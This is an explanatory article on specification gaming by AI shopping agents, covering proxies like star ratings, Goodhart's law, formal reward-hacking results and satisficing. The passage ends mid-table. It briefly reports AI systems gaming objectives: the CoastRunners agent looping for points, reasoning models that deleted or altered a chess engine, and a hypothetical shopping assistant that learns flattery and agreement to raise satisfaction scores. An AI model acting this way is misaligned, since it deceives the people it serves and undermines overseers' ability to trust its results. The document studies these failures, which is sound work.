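# Specification gaming by AI shopping and recommendation agents

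## What shopping agents are asked to do and what they measure instead

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches for products on a person's behalf, compares them, recommends one and sometimes pays for it. People often give these agents a vague quality goal, such as finding "a good office lamp" or "a decent suitcase", without saying what "good" means. The agent can't measure goodness directly, so it compares products by what it can read off a page, such as price, star rating, number of reviews or place in the search results. The lamp that wins on those measures may not be the one that serves the buyer best. AI researchers use the term specification gaming for a related failure, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without achieving what the people who wrote the objective wanted. How well the term fits shopping depends on where the substitute for "good" came from.

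### From request to purchase

Suppose someone types "find me a good office lamp".

An agent asked for a good office lamp can use "office" and "lamp" to narrow its search, but not "good". The shopper may want a lamp that lights a keyboard without glare on the monitor, with an arm that still holds its position after two years, at a fair price. The agent has no information about these preferences unless it asks or has a record of earlier purchases, and agents don't reliably ask. In the autumn of 2026, the payment network Visa sent 22 personal AI agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misinterpreted the shopper's preferences or failed to ask the right questions, such as whether the television had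 to be suitable for gaming. Visa has a stake in payments by agents, so this middling result is slightly more credible than a very good one would have been.

The next step is retrieval, in which the agent queries a store's search engine or product feed. It gets back only some of the lamps on the market, in an order that someone else chose. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) points out that when Meta's agent Muse shops at Walmart, Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them. So the store's ranking has already applied one definition of "good" before the agent compares any products. That definition could be based on relevance, past sales, profit margin or sponsored placement (a listing that appears because a seller paid for it), and outsiders cannot tell in what mix.

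The agent makes its own substitution when it compares lamps. It needs the same attributes for each one, so it uses those in the listings: price, brightness in lumens, star rating, review count, delivery date, and perhaps an endorsement badge such as "Overall Pick," which the shopping site awards. These don't include glare or the condition of the hinge after two years. An agent that reads four hundred reviews can recover part of this information, and thirty complaints about a sagging arm are real evidence. But it still has to convert those complaints into a measure it can use to compare lamps.

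Suppose a shopper asks an agent for a good desk lamp, and the agent is choosing between two that the store returned. Lamp A has 4.7 stars from 12,000 reviews, costs $39 and carries a store badge, while lamp B has 4.5 stars from 300 reviews, costs $44 and has a better joint. An agent that goes by stars and badges picks A. That may well be the right choice, since a lamp that thousands of buyers liked probably works. But the agent has only found the highest-rated lamp among the store's results, and it tells the shopper that this is a good lamp.

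The last step, payment, barely checks quality. A shopper who approves an order can catch a wrong item, a wrong seller or a late delivery date, but can't detect a weak hinge from a confirmation screen. Even catching the visible errors takes some attention. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) points out that an order for the wrong shoe size can still show the right price.

Requests vary a lot in how much room they leave for substitution. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* gives two sample tasks for OpenAI's agents, finding wireless headphones under $150 and reordering paper towels. The reorder leaves almost nothing to interpret. The headphone request sets two conditions that an agent can verify, but neither covers whether the headphones are pleasant to wear for three hours.

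### Which agents are in use in late 2026

Four large companies now offer the public shopping agents or similar tools, which differ mostly in what happens at checkout.

Meta's Muse can browse, choose and check out for a shopper (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*). Meta brought it to the UK in November 2026. GeekRadar reports that a user can ask for a gift, close the app and let Muse carry on comparing options, but must approve each purchase separately, even after connecting the store and saving a payment method.

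OpenAI's equivalent is a set of always-on personal agents called "dots", announced on September 29, 2026, according to *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026). Since November 13 they have been able to pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which is limited at first to Pro subscribers in the United States. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a security check for every purchase, in which the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with something like a fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within spending limits, product categories or time periods that they approve beforehand, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). The timetable is uncertain, since OpenAI's earlier attempt at selling inside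 ChatGPT, Instant Checkout, struggled (Axios, *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, 2026).

Google launched its Universal Cart in Search and the Gemini app in the United States on October 15, 2026. The cart organises items from several retailers, tracks price drops and takes the payment (Ganapathy, 2026, *An intelligent new shopping cart*).

Amazon's Alexa for Shopping had more than 400 million users in a year by the company's count, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026). It comes closest to buying unattended. *How to set up Amazon Alexa's price drop alerts and auto-buy feature* (Godwin, 2026) explains that a shopper can have it track an item's price and buy the item automatically when it goes on sale. But the shopper has already picked the product, so the agent only has to watch the price and doesn't have to interpret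 what the shopper means by "good". OpenAI's plan for full delegation would permit roughly the combination that would matter most here, a vague request with advance approval to pay.

Which agent can choose the lamp also depends on the shop. Amazon blocks outside agents. The shopping channel QVC lets them complete purchases, and Walmart has its own agent, Sparky, take over the basket when a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Gemini, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

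Bisaha reports a National Retail Federation finding that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for shopping over the Thanksgiving weekend. Yet Wahba cites figures showing that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, and that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. For now, then, an agent's criteria for a good product mostly affect people through recommendations, which they act on themselves. A human still makes the purchase, but the agent does the comparison, which rules out most of the options.

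### Proxy, true utility and Goodhart's law

True utility here means how well the chosen product serves the shopper in use, taking its price into account. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what people want, such as a star rating used in place of quality.

A little notation helps to show where a purchase can fall short. Write U(x) for the true utility of product x, P(x) for its score on the proxy, and S for the set of listings that the store returns. The agent picks the product in S with the highest P. The shopper wanted the product with the highest U anywhere on the market. The gap between the two splits into two parts:

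U(best on the market) − U(chosen) = [U(best on the market) − U(best in S)] + [U(best in S) − U(chosen)]

Suppose the best lamp on the market would score 90 for this shopper, the best lamp in the store's list would score 80, and the lamp the agent picks scores 72. The shopper loses 18 points. Ten are lost at retrieval because the list omits the best lamp on the market, and the agent could not recover them by choosing better from that list. The other eight are lost because the agent chooses by the proxy. The proxy causes no loss when it ranks the best lamp in the list first, however badly it ranks the rest, so a crude proxy can work well for years.

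Star ratings may not keep working well as a proxy. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. If sellers learn that agents sort by stars, they have a reason to buy them, and ratings start to reflect sellers' spending instead of customers' opinions. Proxies can also fail without cheating, simply because a system optimizes hard for them, and there is a formal account of when that happens.

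Specification gaming occurs when a system that optimises a stated objective scores highly without producing the intended result. When it arises in training, researchers usually call it reward hacking. A standard example is a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for scoring points in the game. It learned to circle through the same three targets, collecting points, and never finished the course.

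### Three different things that go by one name

People describe all sorts of bad recommendations as an AI "gaming" its goal. In shopping there are at least three different mechanisms behind them.

In the lamp example, the shopper vaguely asked for a "good" lamp, and the agent used the available star ratings as a proxy when it made its choice. Nobody had rewarded it for finding highly rated lamps. A human assistant with the same request and the same web page might do the same, and we would call that a guess, possibly a lazy one. The natural remedy is for the shopper to give more detail or for the agent to ask for it.

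A different problem arises when a developer trains the agent on a proxy and the agent learns to raise it. For example, a developer might reward a shopping assistant for the satisfaction score that shoppers give at the end of each conversation. Over many rounds of training, the assistant will drift towards whatever earns high scores. Recommending better lamps would earn them, but so might a confident tone or warm agreement with the shopper's first idea, because shoppers give the score before they have used the lamp. If scores rise while the lamps get no better, the assistant has gamed its reward, as the boat did. A clearer request would not reliably fix this, because the agent learned the habit in training and brings it to every conversation.

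The operator, the company that runs the agent and writes its standing instructions, may also give it a commercial objective. If an operator tells an agent to favour house brands and it does, the agent has met its specification as intended. The shopper loses out because the operator wanted something else. Operators do have a motive for this. PYMNTS's *Amazon Positions Alexa for Shopping to Counter Third-Party Agents* (2026) describes agents that shop for their users as a possible challenge to Amazon's position in advertising as well as in shopping. Evidence that a given agent puts sales first is harder to find. Walmart says that users of Sparky spend 35% more per order than its average customer, a number Wahba cites as a promising sign for retailers. That could be because Sparky pushes people to buy more, because it helps them find things they wanted anyway, or because its users were already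 big spenders.

Only the trained agent that learned to raise its score is engaged in specification gaming in the strict sense. This requires that a system has been under pressure to score well on an objective, and that it can do so without serving the objective's purpose. A vague request provides no score, and although a commercial instruction does, an agent that follows it gives the operator what the operator wanted.

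The wider use of "specification gaming" is still common, and there are decent reasons for it. The three mechanisms look identical to the shopper, who gets a product that has excellent numbers but disappoints in use. Researchers also use the term more loosely now. In 2025 Palisade Research asked reasoning models to beat a stronger chess engine, and some of them tried to delete or alter the engine. The researchers called that specification gaming, although the models were in use rather than in training. The mechanisms can also mix. An agent may rely on star ratings when a request is vague because its training rewarded answers that cite them, and an operator may pick a training signal because it rises with sales. It is hard to tell from the recommendation alone which mechanism produced it. It is still worth trying to find out, because rewording a request won't help if the cause is a sales target,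 nor will a disclosure rule fix a bad training signal.

### Where the fault might lie

Hardly anyone disputes that shopping agents use proxies. The disagreement is over how much harm this does and whom or what to blame.

One view is that the objective is at fault, because any measurable proxy for quality will diverge from quality if a system optimizes it hard enough. On this view, an agent with an honest operator and a more capable model would still choose the wrong product, and would do so more efficiently.

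Another view is that the problem lies in whom the agent serves. In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher warn that dominant retail platforms will favour themselves if they control the leading agents. Shoppers may find it much harder to detect a biased algorithm that passes for neutral optimisation than a biased salesperson.

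The same two authors also fairly present the view that there is little wrong with shopping agents. Agents can scan billions of listings, follow price histories, read the terms of service and take in thousands of reviews, without the biases and limited attention that mislead human shoppers. On this view, the agent should be compared with a tired person who looks at the first page of results, relies on star ratings just as the agent does, and reads six reviews.

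Much of this depends on facts that people can check. If star ratings follow product quality closely, the objective is less to blame, at least for ordinary goods. If agents given only a vague request pick whatever is listed first or carries a badge, that counts against the optimists, unless shoppers choosing for themselves do it more. If a clearer request fixes most bad choices, the main problem was missing information. How an agent chooses without training on clicks, satisfaction scores or purchases is a separate question from whether such training leaves people worse off. It is also separate from whether a sponsor's money changes the recommendation and whether the shopper notices. All of these tests need a way to tell whether a recommendation was good, and the easiest measure to collect, the shopper's rating at the end of the chat, is itself a proxy.

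## The view that any proxy parts from quality when it is optimised

Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, attribute specification gaming to the objective the agent is given. They argue that an agent searching for the highest score tends to find cases where the proxy and quality differ. How much this matters depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the agent optimises the proxy. Picking the best-rated of 100 lamps applies more pressure than picking the best-rated of five. Training an agent for longer on satisfaction scores also applies more pressure, and in one such experiment shoppers' satisfaction rose while the value of their purchases fell.

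On this view, careful engineering can shrink the gap between a proxy and quality but can't close it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the objectives people give AI systems to contracts, which also fail to cover every case. Contracts still work, partly because people share a sense of what is wrong and apply it where the contract is silent. A friend asked to get a cheap lamp won't steal one, even if nobody mentioned theft. An AI system has only its objective, unless someone finds a way to supply that shared sense as well.

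### Four ways a proxy fails

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) attribute the failure of optimised proxies to noise, extreme values, mistakes about causation and manipulation by others. These causes often occur together.

Noise is the simplest of the four causes. A lamp's rating reflects its quality plus some luck, so the top-rated lamp out of hundreds is probably good but probably also had generous reviewers, and on average its quality will fall short of its rating. Manheim and Garrabrant call this failure "regressional" and consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest of the four to overcome, because an agent can use Bayes' rule to discount scores that rest on little evidence. For example, suppose one lamp has 5.0 stars from four reviews, another has 4.7 stars from 12,000, and similar lamps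 average 4.2. If the agent counts that average as 20 extra reviews for each lamp, the first lamp drops to 4.33 and the second stays at 4.70.

Extreme values of a measure cause trouble because an agent learns how the measure relates to quality from ordinary products, then searches for extraordinary ones. Among desk lamps of 300 to 800 lumens, brighter may well be better. An agent that applies this rule by buying the brightest lamp on the market will get something like a floodlight. Glare hardly mattered in the range where the agent learned the rule, so the rule doesn't account for it. Sometimes the relationship changes abruptly. A lower price usually means a better deal, until it is so low that the lamp is probably counterfeit.

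A causal mistake happens when someone changes the measure, or whatever lies behind it, instead of only selecting by it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they alter the wind. Sales rank could fail in the same way. A lamp that many people chose for themselves is probably decent. But if thousands of agents buy whichever lamp sells best, their purchases push it further up the ranking, which comes to record what agents bought last month. A similar mistake can happen in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical reward model, which scores an AI system's answers, that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

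Manipulation by others includes buying reviews, but sellers also have subtler methods. A seller could list one lamp under ten names, wait for the early reviews and withdraw all but the luckiest listing. Every review would be genuine, but the remaining listing's rating would still overstate the lamp's quality. Rewards can also backfire. If a store gives a badge to sellers with few returns, some will improve their lamps and others will make returns harder. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

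*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to this classification, arguing that "adversarial", the term for manipulation by others, is too broad to be very useful, and that noise doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. The objection about noise matters in practice because noise is much less dangerous than the other categories.

### Objectives that leave something out

A list of failures doesn't show that failure is inevitable. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) looked for conditions under which failure is inevitable when an objective omits something people care about.

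In their model the world has L attributes, and a person wants more of each. Each attribute has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. A machine receives an objective that increases with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others, and it keeps changing the world to raise that objective until it can raise it no further.

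They prove that if this process settles anywhere, every attribute the objective omits will be at its minimum. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without reducing the objective and use the freed resources to improve one that the objective includes, so it would not have finished optimising.

In shopping, this might happen with a lamp manufacturer that can spend $15 on making each lamp and sells to agents that compare brightness and looks. Money spent on the hinge could have gone into brightness or looks instead. If the manufacturer cares only about winning that comparison, it will end up fitting the worst hinge that still lets it sell a lamp.

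A second theorem gives conditions under which driving unmentioned attributes to their floors eventually pushes true utility below any given level. The main condition is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or is undesirable. (Formally, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least a given utility must be compact.) This holds, for example, when attributes contribute separately to utility and resource use, each additional unit adds less and less utility relative to the resources it uses, and those resources never shrink towards zero. The theorem also requires at least one unmentioned attribute to have a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate it with a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but includes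 only two of them in the objective. Whichever two the designer picks, the recommender eventually does more harm than good.

One reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, summarised the result as roughly that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if the space contains arbitrarily bad places. The NeurIPS meta-review also recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. That concern seems right for a single lamp, because a bad one wastes the buyer's money and causes some irritation, or at worst a fire, and an agent that picks from a list can't make the lamps on it any worse. The theorem fits a whole market better, since sellers redesign their products over the years to win whatever comparison buyers use.

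Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two methods can prevent this divergence. If the machine can leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, and the objective values the rest correctly, then gains on the objective are real gains. A shopper gets close to this by asking for "the lamp I have now, but brighter". A person can also keep revising the objective to name whatever matters most at the time, which works if the machine doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough between revisions.

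### When a proxy cannot be gamed

An agent could safely optimise a proxy without limit if raising the proxy's expected score could never lower expected true utility. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a proxy unhackable. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, or rules for how to behave, where one has a higher expected proxy score but the other has higher expected true utility.

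Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe in this sense, because no plan that earns more reward leaves fewer rooms clean. Rewarding it for the attic alone isn't, because cleaning the attic then earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. Leaving things out does no harm here as long as they matter no more in total than any single thing mentioned. A request for a lamp that mentioned only price and star rating would rarely pass an equivalent test, because glare, the hinge and the switch together usually matter more than a few dollars.

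If an agent may use any policy, including one that acts partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as true utility does, or if one of the two measures is constant and so ranks nothing. To see why chance makes the condition so strict, suppose lamp A is worth 10 to the shopper, B is worth 6 and C is worth nothing. A has 4.8 stars, while B and C both have 4.5. The stars never rank a worse lamp above a better one. But tossing a coin between A and C has a higher expected rating than buying B (4.65 against 4.5) and a lower expected value (5 against 6).

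For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks at least some policies and is not a perfect copy of true utility. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the small correction that this result fails if the policies all lie on one line, as they would if each were a blend of the same two. An agent that picks one lamp from a list of 40 is choosing from a finite set, so an unhackable proxy exists in principle. Star ratings are not such a proxy, because they often rank the worse of two lamps higher, which an unhackable proxy must never do.

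These proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and what the agent does in it. The definition is also very strict, because one reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if no agent would ever come across that pair. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Working out how much damage a proxy does requires some account of how often and where it goes wrong.

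### An illustration: more search, worse lamps

The following example is hypothetical. Each listing's quality and rating are expressed in standard deviations from the average, so 0 is an average lamp and +1 is better than about 84% of lamps. Among honest listings, quality and rating follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Each listing is an independent draw, and the agent chooses only by rating, buying the top-rated listing it sees.

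We can choose r by assuming that when two honest products differ in rating, the higher-rated one is better 57% of the time. Researchers found roughly this rate when they compared ratings with product tests. If rating and quality are jointly normal, this probability equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so r = sin(0.07π), or about 0.22.

The top-rated of 100 honest listings has an expected rating of 2.51. Its expected quality is r times that, about 0.55. An agent that could see quality directly would get an expected quality of 2.51, so choosing by rating achieves about a fifth of the possible gain.

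Now suppose some sellers cheat by buying ratings. Each listing has an independent 2% chance of having a bought rating, in which case its rating is exactly +3 and its quality is exactly −1.

| Listings compared | Expected quality, honest ratings only | Chance of at least one bought rating | Expected quality, 2% bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 2% | −0.02 |
| 5 | +0.25 | 10% | +0.13 |
| 8 | +0.31 | 15% | +0.12 |
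| 17 | +0.39 | 29% | 0.00 |
| 100 | +0.55 | 87% | −0.61 |

With eight listings, there is an 85% chance that all are honest, which adds 0.264 to expected quality. Otherwise a bought listing almost always wins, which subtracts 0.147 and leaves about +0.12. With 100 listings, the chance that all are honest is only 13%, which adds 0.073. In 76% of cases a bought listing wins, which subtracts 0.760. In the remaining 11% or so, an honest listing with a rating above +3 wins despite the bought ones, which adds 0.077. The total is −0.61, so an agent that compares 100 lamps does worse on average than one that buys the first lamp it sees.

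Comparing random pairs of listings would barely reveal the cheating, because the higher-rated listing would still be the better product about 55% of the time, down from 57%. The damage is concentrated among the top-scoring listings, which are the ones the agent chooses from.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, explain when to expect this. They model the measure as the true goal plus an error. If the goal and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal fades among the top scores, but extremely slowly. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising the measure further becomes useless but does no harm. If very large errors are common enough, as under a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among the top scores turns negative and further optimisation does harm, which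 is the strong version of the law. For errors of this kind, they suggest that even a correlation of 0.9 doesn't justify selecting more narrowly than about the top 49%.

Star ratings stop at five, so their errors can't follow a power law. Bought ratings still produce a similar result, because the worst products have the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the size of extreme errors depends on the true goal in this way, optimising the measure can in theory do unlimited harm.

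The outcome depends a lot on how common cheating is. If one listing in a thousand had a bought rating, instead of one in fifty, comparing 100 listings would still give a better result than comparing eight (+0.42 against +0.30). With 2% cheating, the best number to compare is about five, but an agent can work that out only if it knows the rate of cheating. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can generally predict the point at which a proxy becomes harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI systems in general. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a briefly specified objective does worse than one that ignores the objective, while an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better.

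### Settling for good enough

If maximising a proxy causes the harm, one remedy is to build agents that don't maximise it. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, designs such agents, and its researchers have used a small model of household shopping to study when this approach helps.

In the model, an agent spends a household's fixed budget on k goods. If it buys an amount x of each, the household's utility is

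u = c₁ log x₁ + c₂ log x₂ + … + cₖ log xₖ

where each c is how much the household values that good. The logarithms mean that further units of a good add less and less, and that buying none of a good the household values is infinitely bad. The best plan is to spend on each good in proportion to its c. The agent follows this plan exactly, but with its own estimates of the values.

In one example with two goods, the household values B twice as much as A, so it would want to spend a third of its money on A. The agent estimates that B is worth six times as much as A and spends only a seventh on A. This leaves the household as badly off as if it had lost about 11% of its budget and spent the rest perfectly. As the agent's estimate of a good's value shrinks towards zero, the loss grows without limit, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

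Maximising an inaccurate estimate is not always a mistake. The researchers generated many households with random values, added random errors to the agent's estimates, and ranked 1,000 random budgets by those estimates. When a typical error was a factor of nearly three, budgets that the agent ranked higher were better on average throughout the ranking. When a typical error was a factor of about 20, quality rose until about the 95th percentile and then dropped sharply, so an agent that took a budget at that percentile did better than one that took its top-ranked budget.

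The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for aiming at an acceptable level instead of the best. The project's version replaces the objective with constraints called aspirations, as *aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* explains. A satisficer might look for a lamp with at least 4.3 stars. An aspiration can also have an upper limit, and *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) uses such limits to build agents that avoid maximising in more situations than a satisficer would. Many lamps may still qualify, and the project's current idea is to use that freedom to choose a safe one, which might mean one with free returns and an established seller.

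The lamp illustration shows what satisficing could gain. Suppose the agent reads listings in random order and buys the first with a rating above +1. If 2% of ratings are bought, its expected quality is +0.18, which is higher than it would get by choosing the top-rated of any number of listings. If no ratings are bought, the same rule yields +0.33, less than the +0.55 from choosing the top-rated of 100. Compared with choosing the top-rated of 100, satisficing therefore loses 0.22 when ratings are honest and gains 0.79 when 2% are bought.

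That only works with a sensible threshold. If the agent accepts only ratings above +2, nearly half the listings that qualify are fakes and expected quality falls to −0.20. The method also relies on the random order, because sellers who can buy ratings may be able to buy a place at the front of the list. In the model of choice studied in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), exploration never settles down if the target is unrealistically high.

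Programmers who write shopping software by hand seem to satisfice without being told to. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes a 2009 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 programs written by computer science students, 41 of which searched for a commodity to buy. Although the students' grades depended on performance, none of the 98 programs computed the exact optimum. Independent judges found that about 72% of the search programs prioritised some goals, stopped at an acceptable result and lowered the threshold for acceptance if the search went badly. Agents built on language models mostly don't follow a stopping rule written by a programmer, so the study may be weak evidence about them.

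An agent that knew how unreliable its information was might not need to satisfice. The household model's designers expect no decline at the top of the ranking if the agent has correct beliefs about the size of its errors. An agent that knew most ratings of exactly +3 were bought would skip those listings and keep maximising. Satisficing is more useful for agents that don't know what is wrong with their proxy, which is probably the usual case.

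### What exactly is wrong with a proxy

With honest ratings, the agent in the illustration did better with every listing it added. It scored 0.55, compared with 2.51 for perfect knowledge, which no shopper has, and zero for picking at random. So the claim that any proxy parts from quality is true even of a rating whose only fault is noise, but it gives no reason to stop using that rating. To show that harder optimisation does harm, alignment researchers need to point to extreme cases, causal mistakes or manipulation. How common these are in shops is an empirical question that no theorem can settle.

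Philosophers disagree about what exactly is wrong when a proxy fails. C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where simple metrics replace rich values, and holds that the metrics distort what people care about. A shopper might get so used to an agent citing stars that a high rating becomes what they want from a lamp. Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but finds it unclear what. Proxies distort values by definition, but they also help people make decisions when their true values are too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to worse outcomes by the standard of what people really value. If the lamp is fine, a shopper who has come to care about stars has lost something on Nguyen's account but perhaps nothing on Neth's.

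Neth also thinks that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell chose the wrong condition for their second theorem. Suppose true utility is the sum of two features, and the best feasible combination is about 3.3 of each. An agent that maximises only the first feature ends up with about 4.25 of it and none of the second. That lowers utility for someone who started with 3 of each, but raises it for someone who started with 2 of each. The theorem's main condition holds in both cases, so it can't determine whether the agent does harm or good. It also excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can plainly fail for those functions too.

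Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, compares the result with the starting point. It holds if some feature the proxy ignores is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than they were. The condition seems plausible for lamps, since a shopper whose old lamp has a working hinge would probably not swap it for any lamp that can't hold itself up. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best feasible state keeps some ignored feature above its minimum. In that case, maximising the proxy misses the best outcome but may still improve on the present one. Both conditions describe where optimisation ends up, not how soon the damage starts.

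Neth doubts that the known remedies fully solve the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the proxy as one goes, but this requires knowing how much each feature matters at each moment, and someone who knew that would hardly need a proxy. Neth is more hopeful about the modest rule of pursuing the proxy until things start getting worse and then stopping. People have to notice the decline to follow this rule, and the effects may be slow to appear, as when a hinge gives way after two years.

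## The view that agents choose better than shoppers do

Economists who are hopeful about shopping agents usually accept that agents rely on proxies, but argue that people do too, and use them badly. An agent may use the same star ratings and prices as a tired shopper, but it can compare every lamp in the store, read all the reviews, and notice that a pack of ten bulbs costs more per bulb than a pack of six. If it misses the best lamp, that is weak evidence against using an agent, because the shopper would probably have missed it too.

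Irrelevant alternatives also sway people. When the retailer Williams-Sonoma introduced a larger, more expensive bread maker, sales of its existing model rose, although that model's price and quality had not changed. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, use this example to show that a purchase depends on which products are displayed together. They also cite a field experiment in which longer lists of recommendations could reduce purchases, partly by discouraging people from starting to search.

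### The search-cost argument

*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues in a 2026 book on the economics of AI, makes the optimists' case most fully. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the costs of using markets, such as learning prices and negotiating terms, shape how firms organise themselves. For a shopper, the main such cost is the time and effort it takes to find out what is on sale and what it is like. These search costs stop people from gathering the information they need to choose well, and agents lower them a lot.

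A standard calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the lamps on sale are worth anything from $0 to $100 to a shopper, after subtracting the price, with all values equally likely. Looking at one lamp reveals its value but takes effort that the shopper would pay $2 to avoid. If the best lamp so far is worth r, the next one beats it with probability (100 − r)/100, and by (100 − r)/2 on average. The shopper should therefore stop once r reaches the point where

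(100 − r)² / 200 = cost of one look

At $2 a look, the shopper takes the first lamp worth at least $80. On average, this takes five looks and yields a lamp worth $90, less $10 of effort. If an agent cuts the cost of a look to two cents, the threshold rises to $98. The search then takes 50 looks on average and yields a lamp worth $99, less $1 of effort. The shopper gains $18, half from a better lamp and half from saved effort.

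An agent can be worth using even if it chooses slightly worse than its owner would. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use agents for some decisions where the agent's choice is no better than their own, or is worse, because using the agent takes so much less work. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority says in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that searching and switching are hardest for households with little time, confidence or capacity for them. Even a mediocre agent might be an improvement for someone who never compares prices.

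Optimists also expect agents to resist persuasion. Some firms profit from customers' mistakes, for example by selling phone contracts that don't suit the way people use their phones. Shahidi and colleagues think sophisticated agents would make this less profitable and would probably ignore advertising that carries no information. In *Brave new world?*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2025) hopes that AI "choice engines" will help people avoid choices that harm their future selves, though the engines might have biases of their own. Early evidence is mixed. Agents in one experiment penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those with an "Overall Pick" badge, according to Columbia Business School.

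If agents steer demand towards better products, sellers have a reason to improve what they make. Shahidi and colleagues describe a virtuous cycle in which producers get clearer signals about what people want and invest in providing it instead of in marketing. This depends on agents being able to tell a good hinge from a bad one. If they can't, the lamp manufacturer still has a reason to fit the worst hinge that will sell. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, predict that once agents can deal with millions of businesses, attention will matter less and good human feedback on products will be the scarce resource.

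Some of these writers work for companies with a stake in the outcome. Rothschild and colleagues are at Microsoft, and one of the Coasean chapter's five authors worked for Amazon when it was published. The chapter still gives reasons for caution. It notes that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which largely didn't happen, and it warns that firms may respond to capable agents by making prices harder to compare. It leaves the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

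### An accurate shortlist that makes a shopper worse off

Guo, Xu and Zhang model a market that fits the optimists' assumptions, in which shoppers are bad at comparing products and an AI knows exactly what is best for each of them. The results are less encouraging than one might expect.

The model has three products, A, B and C, in descending order of quality. In the case below, a store carries A and C, and without AI its customers never come across B. Each shopper values a unit of quality at θ, so a product's true utility is θ × quality − price. When shoppers compare two products, whichever of quality and price differs more in proportion stands out, and they give the other only a fraction δ of its proper weight.

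The AI can see all three products and comes in two versions. One shortlists the two products with the highest true utility for the shopper, who then compares them in the usual biased way. The other chooses the single best product, which the shopper buys unless it is worth less than its price. Sellers know which version is in use and set their prices accordingly.

The table applies the model's price formulas to three lamps, A, B and C, which have 100, 55 and 50 points of quality. The amount shoppers will pay per point is spread evenly from $0 to $2, and δ is 0.7. The table follows one shopper who values a point at 90 cents, so A is worth $90 to that shopper, B $49.50 and C $45. Some prices are very low because the model sets production costs to zero and B and C are close rivals.

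| | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | This shopper buys | Value minus price | Average for all shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $40.00 | not seen | $10.00 | A | $50.00 | $64.08 |
| AI shortlists two | $32.52 | $2.04 | $0.93 | B | $47.46 | $71.74 |
| AI chooses, same prices | $32.52 | $2.04 | $0.93 | A | $57.48 | $72.70 |
| AI chooses, sellers reprice | $46.46 | $2.92 | $1.33 | B | $46.58 | $64.21 |

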